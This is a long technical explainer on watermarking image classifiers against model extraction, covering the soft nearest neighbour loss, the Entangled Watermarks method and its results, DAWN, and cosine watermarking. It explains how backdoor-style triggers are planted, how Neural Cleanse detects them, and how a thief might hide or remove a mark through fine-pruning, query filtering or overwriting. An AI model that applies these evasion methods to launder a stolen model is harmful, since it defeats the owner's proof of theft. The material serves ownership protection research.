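Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, explain the ratio as a probability. If one neighbour of point i is picked at random, with nearer points more likely to be picked, Aᵢ/Bᵢ is the chance that it comes from i's own group. When the groups are far apart, this chance is close to 1 for every point and the loss is close to 0. When most points have their nearest neighbours in the other group, the chance is small and the loss is high.

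For example, suppose T = 1 and four points lie on a line, with one group at 0 and 1 and the other at 3 and 4. The point at 1 has one companion, at distance 1, so A = exp(−1) = 0.368. The points at 3 and 4 are at distances 2 and 3, so B = exp(−1) + exp(−4) + exp(−9) = 0.386. The chance of picking the companion is 0.368/0.386, or about 95%. If the groups alternate instead, with one at 0 and 2 and the other at 1 and 3, the companion of the point at 1 is at distance 2, and both members of the other group are at distance 1. The chance of picking the companion then falls to about 2%.

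| Groups | Point | A | B | −log(A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {3, 4} | 0 (and, by symmetry, 4) | 0.3679 | 0.3680 | 0.0003 |
| {0, 1} and {3, 4} | 1 (and 3) | 0.3679 | 0.3863 | 0.0489 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 0 (and 3) | 0.0183 | 0.3863 | 3.049 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 1 (and 2) | 0.0183 | 0.7541 | 3.718 |

Averaging over the four points gives a loss of about 0.025 for the separate groups and 3.38 for the alternating ones.

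The loss depends on relative distances, and the groups mix when a trigger-set input is as close to ordinary members of the target class as it is to other trigger-set inputs. *Neural Honeytrace*, which uses EWE as a baseline, describes the aim as minimising the distance between the features of marked and natural inputs. That is a fair summary, but shrinking all the distances would not by itself mix the groups.

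### Where the loss came from

The soft nearest neighbour loss is older than model watermarking and was designed to keep groups apart. In *Learning a Nonlinear Embedding by Preserving Class Neighbourhood Structure* (2007), Salakhutdinov and Hinton trained a network to turn each image of a handwritten digit into 30 numbers, so that a new digit could be classified by the labels of its nearest neighbours. They defined the same neighbour probabilities, without a temperature, and gave two possible training objectives. The first, taken from earlier work by Goldberger and others, is the sum of the probabilities that each point picks a neighbour of its own class. The second is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. The soft nearest neighbour loss is the second objective with its sign reversed, averaged over the points, and with the squared distances divided by the temperature T.

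Salakhutdinov and Hinton found that the version without logarithms worked slightly better. They suspected that the logarithmic version was too sensitive to outliers, because it heavily penalises any point that has no member of its own class nearby. Frosst and colleagues later added the temperature. (Jia and colleagues credit the loss in their text to "Srivastava and Hinton", but their own reference is to the 2007 paper by Salakhutdinov and Hinton.)

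Frosst and colleagues also trained classifiers to keep cross-entropy low while making the soft nearest neighbour loss between the task's classes *high* in the hidden layers. Mixing the classes in this way need not harm classification, because only the end of the network has to separate them, and earlier layers can use features that several classes share. Average accuracy on Fashion-MNIST rose from 90.25% to 91.06%. On CIFAR-10, over 100 runs, it rose only from 89.71% to 89.90%. An automatic search on CIFAR-10 that allowed either sign for the extra term converged on values that increased the mixing.

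So mixing representations need not reduce accuracy. EWE's watermark might still reduce it, because Frosst and colleagues mixed the representations of ordinary, correctly labeled classes, while EWE adds inputs with wrong labels.

Mixing the task's classes with one another would not protect a mark either. Frosst and colleagues found that this mixing made unfamiliar inputs stand out more. A network they trained this way on photographs of house numbers represented CIFAR-10 images as a distinct cluster, while an ordinary network represented them close to the house numbers. A trigger set of unfamiliar images might therefore end up further from the task's own images. EWE avoids this by making the trigger-set inputs one of the two groups it mixes.

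Frosst and colleagues had already used the loss to compare two groups in this way. To measure how well a generator's images blended in with real ones, they labelled half of a batch "real" and half "synthetic" and computed the loss. They also trained a generator to maximise the loss directly on pixel values. This produced realistic digits but did not work for CIFAR-10, most likely because the pixel distance between two photographs is a poor measure of how similar their content is. EWE computes the loss on representations, where distance depends more on content.

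### What the temperature changes

The temperature T sets how far away a point can be and still affect the loss. When T is low, exp(−d²/T) falls off quickly with distance d, so only the nearest points count. Raising T makes more distant points count too, until every point counts almost equally and the loss barely depends on how the points are arranged.

| Groups | T = 1 | T = 10 | T very large |
|---|---|---|---|
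| {0, 1} and {3, 4} | 0.025 | 0.65 | 1.10 |
| {0, 2} and {1, 3} | 3.38 | 1.20 | 1.10 |

The common limit of 1.10 is log 3, because each point has three possible neighbours, one of which belongs to its own group.

A badly chosen temperature can stop the loss from guiding training. Suppose one group has points at 0 and 1 and the other has points at 10 and 11. At T = 1, the loss is about 10⁻³⁵, and moving the groups slightly closer hardly changes it, so the gradient is too small to guide the network. At T = 100, the loss is 0.56, and moving the points changes it noticeably. Distances between representations differ from layer to layer and change during training, so an owner cannot easily pick a good temperature in advance.

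Frosst and colleagues deal with this by defining the loss as its minimum over all temperatures. In practice, they start from a preset T and adjust it by gradient descent each time they compute the loss. They found that adjusting 1/T instead was more stable. Because the loss approaches a fixed limit as T grows, its minimum cannot exceed that limit, which is 1.10 for two pairs of points and log(127/63), or about 0.70, for 64 trigger-set inputs and 64 ordinary ones. Training a network to raise the loss therefore cannot increase it indefinitely by scattering a few points far from their own group.

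EWE keeps a separate temperature for each layer it entangles. During training, it updates the temperatures to lower the loss and the network's parameters to raise it. At the start, when the groups are still well separated, lowering T brings the loss towards zero, as in the first row of the table, and can remove the gradient that would have drawn the groups together. *Class-feature Watermark* argues that optimising the parameters and temperatures jointly makes it hard to balance entanglement against accuracy, and instead measures entanglement by the smallest cosine similarity between the two groups' representations at any layer.

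### Choosing the inputs

The owner first chooses a target class and a source of images for the trigger set. The images can come from another class of the same task, called the source class. With a clothing classifier, the owner might choose bags as the source class and shirts as the target. The images can also come from a different dataset, as long as the network accepts them as input. The owner then adds a trigger, such as a small white square, to each image and gives it the target label.

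An image from the source must not belong to the target class, either before or after the trigger is added, or the label would prove nothing. If the source is the digit 1 and the target is 7, a bar across the top of the 1 would be a useless trigger, because every good digit classifier would classify the result as a 7. The whole trigger set has to blend in with a single class, so all its inputs have the same label and a flaw of this kind could affect most of them.

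### Placing the trigger

A trigger in an arbitrary corner may be hard to entangle, since the network may rely little on that corner for its ordinary task. Jia and colleagues use the gradient of the soft nearest neighbour loss to choose a better position. They compute the loss between images from the source and ordinary images of the target class, then calculate how it would change if each pixel of the source images became slightly brighter. This gives a map of gradient values with the same shape as the image. They slide the trigger over the map, add up the values it covers at each position, and put it where the total is largest.

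For example, suppose a strip of six pixels has gradient values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.0, and the trigger is two white pixels wide. The gradient values at the trigger's five possible positions add up to 0.3, 0.9, 1.6, 1.2 and 0.3, so the trigger goes on the third and fourth pixels, where the total is highest. Brightening those two pixels should do the most to mix the source images with the target class.

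The gradient is only a rough guide to where the white square should go, because it predicts the effect of a very small change and the square can be a large one. It also depends on the network's parameters, which change during training. But the position only has to be a good starting point, because the network then learns to bring the two groups together.

### Adjusting the inputs

Putting the trigger where it already makes an image resemble the target class creates a risk. An independent model may use similar features and give the target label too. EWE therefore has an optional step that changes the trigger-set inputs to make this less likely. It uses the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises a chosen loss:

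new input = old input + ε × sign(gradient of the loss with respect to the input)

If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, each pixel becomes lighter or darker by 0.05. The loss here is the cross-entropy for the target label. Raising this loss lowers the probability of that label, so a model that never learned the watermark is less likely to assign the label to the altered input.

A further optional step applies the same method to the soft nearest neighbour loss. This moves the inputs towards the target class in the network's representations, which makes them easier to entangle. The two adjustments can work against each other, because an input whose representation is closer to those of shirts will often also have a higher probability of being labelled "shirt".

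This conflict affects the whole design, not only these steps. A copy inherits the mark if it learns the features that connect the trigger to the target class, but an independent model may also learn some of those features if they are useful for the task. The owner therefore needs trigger-set inputs that are close enough to the target class for a copy to inherit the mark, but not so close that every competent model classifies them the same way.

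### The training loss

Jia and colleagues combine the two objectives in one loss:

L = cross-entropy − κ Σₗ SNNLₗ

SNNLₗ is the soft nearest neighbour loss between the two groups at layer l, computed with that layer's own temperature, and κ (kappa) is a positive number that the owner chooses. Training minimizes L, and because of the minus sign, it can do so by increasing the soft nearest neighbour losses, which mixes the groups. With a plus sign, training would separate them, as Salakhutdinov and Hinton wanted to do with their classes.

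In the four-point example, moving the second group from 3 and 4 to 1.5 and 2.5 raises the loss at T = 1 from 0.025 to 0.74. Training moves representations in a similar way, but it cannot move them one by one. It can only change the network's parameters, and every change also affects the representations of ordinary inputs.

To see why κ matters, suppose training could produce either of two networks. The first has a cross-entropy of 0.10 and a summed soft nearest neighbour loss of 0.05. The second classifies slightly worse, with a cross-entropy of 0.14, but mixes the groups much better, with a summed loss of 0.60.

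| κ | L for the more accurate network | L for the more entangled network | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0995 | 0.134 | More accurate |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.08 | More entangled |

A small κ produces something close to an ordinary backdoor, which an extracted copy of the model is likely to lack. Increasing κ makes training mix the groups more, but at the expense of accuracy. This loss of accuracy is easiest to see when the trigger-set inputs come from one of the task's classes. A picture of a bag with a small white square is still mostly a picture of a bag, so a network that represents it as a shirt may also start to confuse plain bags with shirts.

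### The training loop

Training alternates between ordinary and marked batches:

1. The owner takes a batch of ordinary training inputs with their correct labels and updates the parameters to lower the cross-entropy. The soft nearest neighbour term plays no part, since the batch has no trigger-set inputs to compare.
2. After a set number of ordinary batches, the owner takes a marked batch, which combines trigger-set inputs with ordinary members of the target class. The network computes its answer and its representations for each input.
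3. The owner computes the cross-entropy with the target label for the whole batch. For the soft nearest neighbour loss, the owner uses a different set of labels, which only record whether each input comes from the trigger set.
4. The owner updates the parameters to lower L, and adjusts the temperature of each layer.
5. The owner repeats these steps until the loss stops improving.

In step 3, the class labels train the network to output "shirt" for both a real shirt and a stamped bag. The group labels let the owner measure whether the network still represents the two differently before producing that output.

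The owner also has to choose the ratio of ordinary to marked batches. Every input in a marked batch has the target label, so frequent marked batches bias the network towards the target class. With ten equally common classes and one marked batch in every ten, the target label makes up 19% of training labels instead of 10%. If marked batches are too rare, the ordinary batches may undo much of the mixing between one marked batch and the next. Jia and colleagues separately examined the effects of κ, the temperature, the pair of classes and this ratio.

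The extra loss also takes computing time, because it compares every pair of inputs in a marked batch at each entangled layer. Working in batches keeps this manageable, since a batch of 128 has 8,128 pairs and a training set of 50,000 images has about 1.25 billion. Jia and colleagues discuss entangling only the last layers to reduce the computing time.

This choice fits what Frosst and colleagues saw in an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. During training, the classes stayed about as mixed or became more mixed in the earlier blocks of layers, and steadily separated only in the final block. Early layers seem to find features that many kinds of image share, so trigger-set inputs may already have a good deal in common with the target class there. A network is more likely to develop separate routes for the watermark and the task in its late layers.

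The attacker never sees these representations, and in the two-input network a shared neuron was not enough to preserve the watermark. EWE therefore depends on the copy developing features similar to the source model's as it learns to give the same answers. This is plausible when both networks learn the same task from similar images, but the training loss does not enforce it, because the source model is trained without a copy.

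### Why residual networks are harder to entangle

Jia and colleagues had more difficulty with residual networks, a common design for deep image classifiers that includes ResNet-18. A plain layer replaces the representation h it receives with a new one, F(h). A residual block adds its result to what it received:

output = h + F(h)

The path that carries h forward unchanged is called a skip connection. It makes very deep networks easier to train, because when changing h further wouldn't help, training only has to bring the block's F(h) close to zero.

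The skip connection also carries forward the differences that EWE is trying to remove. Let a be the representation of a trigger-set input and b that of an ordinary member of the target class. After a residual block, the difference between them is

(a − b) + (F(a) − F(b))

If the two inputs differ in only one of the values in h, a plain layer can remove the difference by giving that value a weight of zero. If a residual block's F gives it a weight of zero, F(a) equals F(b) and the whole difference a − b passes through to the next block. To remove the difference, the block has to compute it accurately and subtract it. Suppose the value is 5 for the trigger-set input and 1 for the ordinary one. The block could make the two equal by adding −4 to the first and nothing to the second, but it would have to learn this correction and keep it correct while all the earlier layers are still changing.

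This is harder when the trigger-set inputs come from the task's own classes. A stamped bag and a plain bag share nearly all their pixels, and the skip connections carry this shared information deep into the network. The network then has to group the stamped bag's representation with the shirts while keeping the plain bag's separate, using only the small square to distinguish them. Increasing the entanglement risks grouping the plain bags with the shirts too.

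For residual networks, Jia and colleagues therefore use images from outside the task, such as pictures of digits for a clothing classifier. Customers are not supposed to submit digits, so the classifier doesn't need to distinguish them from shirts. The network can use all of a digit's features to move the image towards the target class, which conflicts much less with classifying clothes. The skip connections remain, but the network no longer has to treat two nearly identical images differently.

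The drawback of outside images is that they start out less similar to the attacker's queries, so the entanglement has to overcome a larger difference for the copy to pick up the watermark. They also carry the same risk as IBM's unrelated images, since an independent model might happen to put them all in the target class.

Residual networks can also cause numerical errors, because their hidden layers may hold a very large number of values and squared distances grow with that number. At T = 1, a squared distance of 1,000 gives exp(−1,000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. If that happens for every neighbour of a point, the ratio A/B becomes zero divided by zero. For large residual networks, Frosst and colleagues replaced the squared distance with the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two representations. It lies between 0 and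 2 however many values the layer has.

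## What the entangled watermark experiments found

EWE's training loss only encourages the source model to mix the two groups of inputs, so Jia and colleagues had to test whether an extracted copy inherits the mark. In results published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2021, they found the mark in every kind of copy they tested, but it was strong on simple tasks and weak on colour photographs.

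### Data, networks and attacker

The experiments used five datasets and tested six combinations of dataset and network. Small convolutional networks classified the digits in MNIST and the clothing in Fashion-MNIST. ResNet-18 classified CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and, in a second run, Fashion-MNIST. A recurrent network, which reads its input as a sequence, classified Speech Commands, a collection of recordings of single spoken words.

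For comparison, Jia and colleagues also trained source models with an ordinary watermark. These models learned the trigger set's target label through cross-entropy alone, with no entanglement term in the loss.

The attacker knows the source model's architecture and uses the model to label the owner's training inputs. The attacker may know that the owner uses watermarks, but does not know the trigger or the training settings.

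This attacker is well placed to make an accurate copy, because few real thieves would have such suitable inputs, but it may not be the hardest one for the watermark to survive. EWE mixes the trigger set with ordinary training inputs of the target class, and this attacker sends those inputs among its queries. A copy with the same architecture is also more likely to develop similar features. An attacker with different photographs and a different network might get a less accurate copy that carries less of the watermark.

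### How much of the mark survived

For the watermark success rates in the table, Jia and colleagues subtracted the rate at which an unmarked model gives the target label, so zero means no sign of the watermark. The figures after ± show the spread over repeated runs.

| Data and network | Source accuracy, ordinary mark (%) | Source accuracy, EWE (%) | EWE mark in source (%) | Ordinary mark in copy (%) | EWE mark in copy (%) |
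|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.03 | 98.91 | 99.9 | 0.31 ± 0.2 | 65.68 ± 10.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 90.48 | 90.31 | 87.83 | 8.96 ± 8.3 | 58.1 ± 13.0 |
| Speech Commands, recurrent | 98.11 | 97.5 | 96.49 | 3.55 ± 1.9 | 41.65 ± 22.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 91.64 | 88.33 | 94.24 | 5.68 ± 11.8 | 24.63 ± 18.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.82 | 85.41 | 25.74 | 7.83 ± 14.2 | 18.74 ± 12.3 |
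| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.11 | 53.85 | 67.87 | 8.31 ± 15.1 | 21.55 ± 9.8 |

In extracted copies, the entangled watermark (EWE) had an average success rate of 38.39%, compared with 5.77% for the ordinary watermark. For the convolutional and recurrent networks, the gap is far too large to be due to chance. On MNIST, the ordinary watermark almost disappeared, while about two thirds of the entangled watermark survived.

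The ResNet-18 results are much less conclusive. On CIFAR-10, the averages for the entangled and ordinary marks differ by about 11 percentage points, which is less than the spread of either. Some copies of an EWE model must therefore have had a weaker mark than some copies of an ordinarily marked model. An owner has only one source model and perhaps one suspected copy, so the spread matters as much as the average.

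CIFAR-10 is also unusual because the source model itself gave the target label to only 25.74% of the trigger set, so the mark could not be strong in a copy. Extraction preserved about 73% of the mark, the largest share in any of the experiments, compared with 66% on MNIST and 26% for ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST. The poor result on CIFAR-10 therefore comes mainly from embedding, whereas on Fashion-MNIST the larger network learned the mark well but most of it was lost in extraction. A fix for one of these problems may not help with the other.

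Ordinary watermarks can score far above 25.74% in the source model. Adi and colleagues had already fully embedded theirs in networks with the same architecture, and those networks were also more accurate than the EWE models, by about 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. The 2021 results therefore leave open how much entanglement would reduce accuracy in a network trained to the standard a commercial owner would expect. *Class-feature Watermark* later retested EWE on CIFAR-10 and found that its watermark transferred well to copies but lowered accuracy by 1.5%.

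Jia and colleagues report that EWE lowers accuracy by an average of 0.81 percentage points compared with the ordinary watermark. Any loss from the ordinary watermark itself is additional. The average depends heavily on one of the six combinations, ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, which lost 3.31 points. The other five lost 0.31 on average, and none lost more than 0.61.

Fashion-MNIST is the only dataset tested with two networks. Moving from the small convolutional network to ResNet-18 cut the watermark's success rate in the copied model from 58.1% to 24.63% and raised the accuracy loss from watermarking from 0.17 to 3.31 percentage points. The skip connections may explain much of this. But the trigger set also changed, because the owner uses images from outside the task for residual networks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

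### How many matching answers prove a copy

A watermark success rate well below 100% can still be good evidence of theft. Jia and colleagues say in their abstract that an owner can claim ownership of a stolen copy with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries. The owner uses a statistical test, which assumes that the suspect model was not stolen and gives the target label only by chance. The owner rejects this assumption if chance would rarely produce so many matching answers.

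Suppose the task has ten classes and the owner sends 100 trigger-set inputs. If an innocent model picks the target label with probability 1/10 each time, independently, the expected number of hits is

100 × 1/10 = 10

and the standard deviation, the typical distance from that expectation, is

√(100 × 1/10 × 9/10) = 3

Sixteen hits is two standard deviations above the expected number. An innocent model gets 16 or more hits about 4% of the time and 15 or more about 7% of the time, so 16 is the lowest decision threshold that keeps the false positive rate below 5%.

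A copy with a success rate of 65.68%, the MNIST average, gets about 66 hits in 100 queries and passes easily. Ten queries would be almost enough, because the copy would then need only four hits and would get fewer than that only about once in 43 tests.

By contrast, a copy with a rate of 18.74%, the CIFAR-10 average, gives a mean of about 19 hits, with a standard deviation of 3.9. It would get fewer than 16 hits, and so fail the test, roughly one time in five.

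The 95% describes only false alarms, in which the owner accuses an innocent model, so it doesn't limit how often a stolen model passes as innocent. Only more queries or a stronger mark can reduce both errors at once. The next table gives the calculation for a copy with a rate of 18.74%.

| Queries | Permitted false alarms | Hits needed | Actual false alarms | Missed copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
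| 100 | 5% | 16 | 4.0% | 21% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 21 | 0.08% | 68% |
| 200 | 5% | 28 | 4.4% | 3% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 35 | 0.08% | 30% |

The probability that a flagged model is a copy also depends on how common copies are among the models tested, so it can be far below 95% even when the test has 95% confidence. Suppose an owner tests 1,000 classifiers found online, ten of which are copies that respond to the watermark at the CIFAR-10 rate. With 100 queries and a threshold of 16, the owner catches about eight copies but also flags about 40 innocent models, so five out of six accusations are false. With 200 queries and a threshold of 35, the owner catches seven copies and flags about one innocent model. The 100-query test is therefore a poor way to search a marketplace, though it is adequate for an owner who already has other grounds to suspect a particular competitor.

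These calculations treat 18.74% as the share of inputs that receive the target label. The published rates have the unmarked model's rate subtracted, so this is right only if unmarked models almost never give that label. The optional adjustment of the trigger set is meant to ensure that. If unmarked models give the label 10% of the time, a CIFAR-10 copy produces about 29 hits, and the test misses it only about once in 1,000 attempts.

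If innocent models gave the target label to 20% of the trigger set instead of one in ten, nearly nine in ten of them would reach 16 hits and be falsely accused. An innocent model may also treat most of the inputs alike, as with IBM's unrelated images. Its answers would then not be independent, and the standard deviation of 3 would be too small. Measuring the rate on several independent models is better than assuming one in ten.

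The spread between runs also matters, because a CIFAR-10 copy one spread below the average has a net rate of about 6%. Even with ten chance hits added, it would fail the 100-query test about four times in ten. An owner can reduce this risk in advance by extracting a few copies of the source model, checking how much of the mark they carry, and retraining with other settings if they carry too little.

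The same rate of target-label answers is stronger evidence of copying when there are more classes. On CIFAR-100, an innocent model that answers at random gives the target label to one input in 100, so four hits out of 100 are enough for 95% confidence. A copy that gives the target label at the CIFAR-100 average of 21.55% gets about 22 hits and almost never gets fewer than four. The test therefore works much better on CIFAR-100 copies than on CIFAR-10 copies, even though the watermark is about as strong in both.

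### Attempts to remove or hide the mark

An attacker who suspects a watermark can try to remove it as well as extract the model. Jia and colleagues considered several ways to do this and argue that each would either reduce the accuracy of the attacker's model or require more computation. The strength of this argument depends on how much accuracy the attacker would lose or how much more computation they would need.

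Pruning here means deleting neurons that ordinary inputs rarely activate. EWE is meant to leave no neurons that serve only the watermark, and in the experiments pruning did not remove the watermark without reducing accuracy.

Fine-pruning is a more serious threat than pruning alone because it continues to train the network after the deletions, which can recover some of the lost accuracy. It still did not give the attacker an accurate copy free of the watermark. Wang, Yao and colleagues also found, in *Neural Cleanse*, that fine-pruning quickly reduced the performance of a traffic-sign classifier.

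*Neural Cleanse* is a method for detecting backdoors. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to inputs from all the other classes. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the target class should need an unusually small pattern. To measure how unusual each pattern is, Wang and colleagues take the median pattern size over all the classes and then the median distance from it. They multiply this median distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median size divided by the result. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, a class with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier, and the method flags it if its pattern is smaller than the rest.

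For example, suppose the median pattern covers 60 pixels and the median distance from it is 8, which becomes 11.9 after scaling. A class that needs only 12 pixels is 48 below the median, so its index is 48/11.9, or about 4, and it looks like a backdoor target. A class that needs 45 pixels has an index of about 1.3 and does not stand out.

The model with the ordinary mark had an index of 8.84, far above the threshold, while the EWE model's index was 1.24, below it. An attacker who relied on this detector would conclude that the EWE model was clean. This is some of the best evidence in the 2021 paper that entanglement changes how a network stores a mark, because the detector searches for the kind of shortcut that forms when a network learns the mark separately from its main task.

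This result still covers only one detector. The basic search looks for a pattern that works on inputs of every class, whereas EWE's trigger need only work on images from its source. Wang and colleagues foresaw backdoors restricted to certain classes and proposed a modified search for them. The time needed to run a detector is not much of a deterrent either. On a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes, the basic search took 14.6 seconds per class on one graphics processor. At that speed, ten classes would take under three minutes.

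An attacker might instead guess which two classes the owner used as source and target, then train the copy to separate them. Ten classes allow 90 ordered pairs and 100 classes allow 9,900, so trying them all multiplies the computation. Separating inputs that share features with the target class also risks reducing accuracy on that class. The attacker can't check a guess, because measuring the watermark requires the secret trigger set. If the source images come from another dataset, there is no short list of pairs to try. An attacker could still separate only the most similar pairs of classes, without being certain that this would remove the watermark.

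A thief can also train a second watermark into the copy to claim to be the original owner, which may weaken the first mark. If the first mark survives, the owner can answer the claim by having a judge test both models, since the thief's copy contains both marks and the owner's model contains only one. So the thief gains most by overwriting the owner's mark, which requires sacrificing accuracy or using more computation.

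A thief who sells query access to the copied model could leave the watermark in place and filter out the owner's test queries. An anomaly filter detects inputs unlike those of the task and refuses them or returns a random label. It inevitably flags some honest customers' inputs too, which makes the service less accurate for them.

A filter must catch more of the trigger-set inputs to hide a stronger watermark. Suppose a copy gives the target label to 58 of 100 trigger-set inputs. If a filter catches 80 of the 100 and answers them at random among ten classes, about 8 of those answers hit the target by chance, and the remaining 20 inputs give about 12 more hits. The total of 20 still passes the 16-hit threshold. The filter has to catch about 90 inputs to bring the total down to 15. If the copy gives the target label to only 25% of the trigger set, catching about 65 is enough.

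Filtering is probably easiest against residual networks, because EWE draws their trigger set from outside the task. A handwritten digit is easy to tell apart from a photograph of a shoe, and few honest customers of a clothing classifier would send one, so the thief's copy would lose very little accuracy from the filter. Copies of residual networks also have some of the weakest watermarks.

Transfer learning, in which the attacker retrains the copy for a related task, also has a drawback for the attacker, who needs labelled data for another round of training. It makes the owner's test harder to carry out, because the new task may not include the target class. But a model that does a different task may no longer compete with the owner's.

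Extra computation is the weaker of the two deterrents in the general reply. Shafieinejad and colleagues found that extraction can take longer than training the source model, so a thief who uses it to avoid paying for 50,000 labels has already accepted a long computation and will not be put off by a few more hours of training. Loss of accuracy is a better deterrent, since accuracy is what the thief wants to steal, but it works only if every effective attack causes it. Later tests suggest that some do not. Lukas and colleagues found that none of the eleven schemes they examined, including EWE, withstood all attacks, and *Class-feature Watermark* reports that an attacker can remove EWE after extraction with little loss of accuracy.

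### Limits that Jia and colleagues concede

EWE depends on keeping its settings secret. Someone who knows the trigger, the source class and the target class can attack the watermark directly. Protecting these settings is harder than keeping a password secret, because verification reveals part of them. Whoever holds the suspect model can record every trigger-set input the owner sends to it. Since all the inputs share a trigger and a target label, a few recorded queries could give away the rest. The randomly labelled images of Adi and colleagues don't have this weakness, because knowing one image and its label doesn't help someone work out the others.

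EWE also makes training more expensive. It needs 1.5 to 2 times as much training data as ordinary training, counting the watermarked batches, and must also compute the soft nearest neighbour loss. The added cost was small for the networks of 2021, which were small themselves, but for a large model it could add substantially to the largest single cost of development. An owner who tries several settings to get a strong watermark pays this added cost for each training run.

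Tasks with many classes are harder to watermark. CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so the target class has 500 ordinary images instead of 5,000. This gives the network fewer examples to mix with the trigger set, and the target class has more close neighbours that the mixing can disturb. Chance hits are rarer with more classes, which partly offsets these problems at verification. The experiments used at most 100 classes, a tenth of the number in ImageNet, on which Adi and colleagues had already tested their watermark.

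The remaining limitation is that the watermark survives poorly in copies of deeper networks, which is probably the most serious problem for a commercial owner. ResNet-18 was the deepest network in the experiments, though small for image classification even then, and the watermark's average success rate in its copies was below 25% in all three combinations. More layers give the network more places to process the watermark and the task separately, and the owner has to balance entanglement against accuracy at each layer that the loss covers.

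## Evidence of ownership without retraining the model

An owner who wants an entangled watermark must retrain the source model and lose some accuracy, which is unattractive when customers already use the classifier. Other methods leave the trained parameters unchanged. The owner can alter some of the answers that the query interface returns, or look for behaviour the model already has and an extracted copy is likely to share.

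### False answers that become a trigger set

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that sits between the source model and its customers and returns a wrong label for a small share of queries. An attacker who trains a copy on the answers also trains it on the wrong ones, and the copy memorises them. These inputs and their wrong labels are the trigger set. Ordinary watermarks don't carry over to a copy because the attacker's queries never include the secret inputs, but DAWN takes its secret inputs from the attacker's own queries.

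The system can't pick the queries afresh each time. An attacker who sent the same image twice, or from two accounts, would then sometimes get two different labels and could discard that image. Szyller and colleagues therefore use a keyed hash, a hash function that mixes in a secret key so that nobody without the key can predict the result. It turns each image into 256 bits. The system reads the first 128 bits as a whole number h and gives a false answer if

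h < r × 2¹²⁸

where r is the share of queries that should get one. The other 128 bits determine how the system shuffles the highest probabilities in the model's answer, and so which wrong class comes out on top. Both choices depend only on the image and the key, so a repeated query always gets the same answer.

A hash also changes completely when one pixel changes, so an attacker could send an image along with several slightly noisy versions of it and spot a false answer because it differs from the others. To prevent this, the system can hash a coarse description of the image instead. It takes the values at a middle layer of the source model and replaces each with 1 if it is above its median for the training data, or 0 if it is below. Slight noise usually leaves this description unchanged. In a test on MNIST with small amounts of noise, more than 85% of the false answers stayed consistent.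 The main experiments hashed the raw image, so they did not test whether the mark survives when this protection is used.

### What customers lose, and how to tell them apart

The owner sets r by dividing the number of false answers a copy must contain by the number of queries that extraction takes. Szyller and colleagues used a decision threshold of 50% and assumed a million customers, each with a separate trigger set. To keep the chance that any of these sets would match an innocent model below 2⁻⁶⁴, they needed 109 false answers with ten classes and 27 with 256 classes. Extracting their MNIST classifier took 25,600 queries, so r was 109/25,600, or 0.43%. That was the highest rate among their six models, and the lowest was 0.027%.

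Honest customers get false answers at the same rate as attackers because the system does not distinguish between them. The average loss is small, but a customer whose image is selected gets the same wrong answer however often they ask. Szyller and colleagues mention medical imaging as a field where attackers lack the data to remove the mark, but a deliberately wrong answer there could do serious harm.

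Because customers send different images, they get different trigger sets. The owner publishes a commitment to each set and can later test a suspect model on all of them to identify whose queries produced it. This test would not distinguish between two customers who submitted the same public image collection, since both would receive the same false answers. An attacker can also split the queries among several accounts, which leaves fewer false answers in each, so the owner has to raise r in proportion. For the 256-class model, the owner could cover 35 colluding accounts and still give fewer than 1% false answers.

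Szyller and colleagues tested the system against two kinds of extraction, one with mostly artificial queries and one with 100,000 photographs from ImageNet.

| Task and network | Queries | Source accuracy (%) | Copy accuracy (%) | Watermark success rate in copy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers | Mostly artificial | 98.71 | 78.93 | 100 |
| Traffic signs, 5 layers | Mostly artificial | 91.50 | 61.43 | 98.23 |
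| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | Mostly artificial | 84.53 | 60.95 | 71.17 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-34 | Photographs | 98.42 | 97.72 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | Photographs | 94.66 | 88.41 | 100 |
| Caltech-256 (objects), ResNet-34 | Photographs | 74.62 | 71.98 | 93.54 |

Every copy passed the 50% threshold. In the paper's later tests, the larger traffic-sign model scored 72.54%, which would also pass. ResNet-34 is deeper than ResNet-18, in which EWE's mark averaged below 25% after extraction. Depth hinders DAWN less because a large network can easily memorise a hundred isolated errors.

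Only the owner's interface gives false answers, so an attacker can weaken the mark by using the first copy to label fresh images and training a second copy on them. In the second copies, the success rate fell to between 3% and 18%, and the three ResNet-34 models lost only another 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. DAWN also gives no evidence against someone who steals the parameters, because it never marks the source model.

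### A periodic signal in soft labels

An attacker with access to several competing classifiers can average their answers and train a copy on the result, which is called ensemble distillation. Averaging tends to erase false labels. Suppose one classifier falsely gives "dog" a probability of 0.05 for a picture of a dog, while three others give it 0.90. The average is 0.69, so the copy learns the correct label.

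Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*, spread the mark over every answer instead. The owner's key consists of a target class, a frequency f and a random direction v in the space of images. Multiplying each pixel by the matching entry of v and adding up the products gives one number, p(x), for each image x. If the model's probability for the target class is q, the interface returns

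(q + ε(1 + cos(f p(x)))) / (1 + 2ε)

where ε sets the strength of the signal. The other classes share the opposite wave, so the probabilities still add up to 1. With ε = 0.05, a probability of 0.80 becomes something between 0.73 and 0.82, depending on p(x). To anyone who doesn't know v, the changes look like noise.

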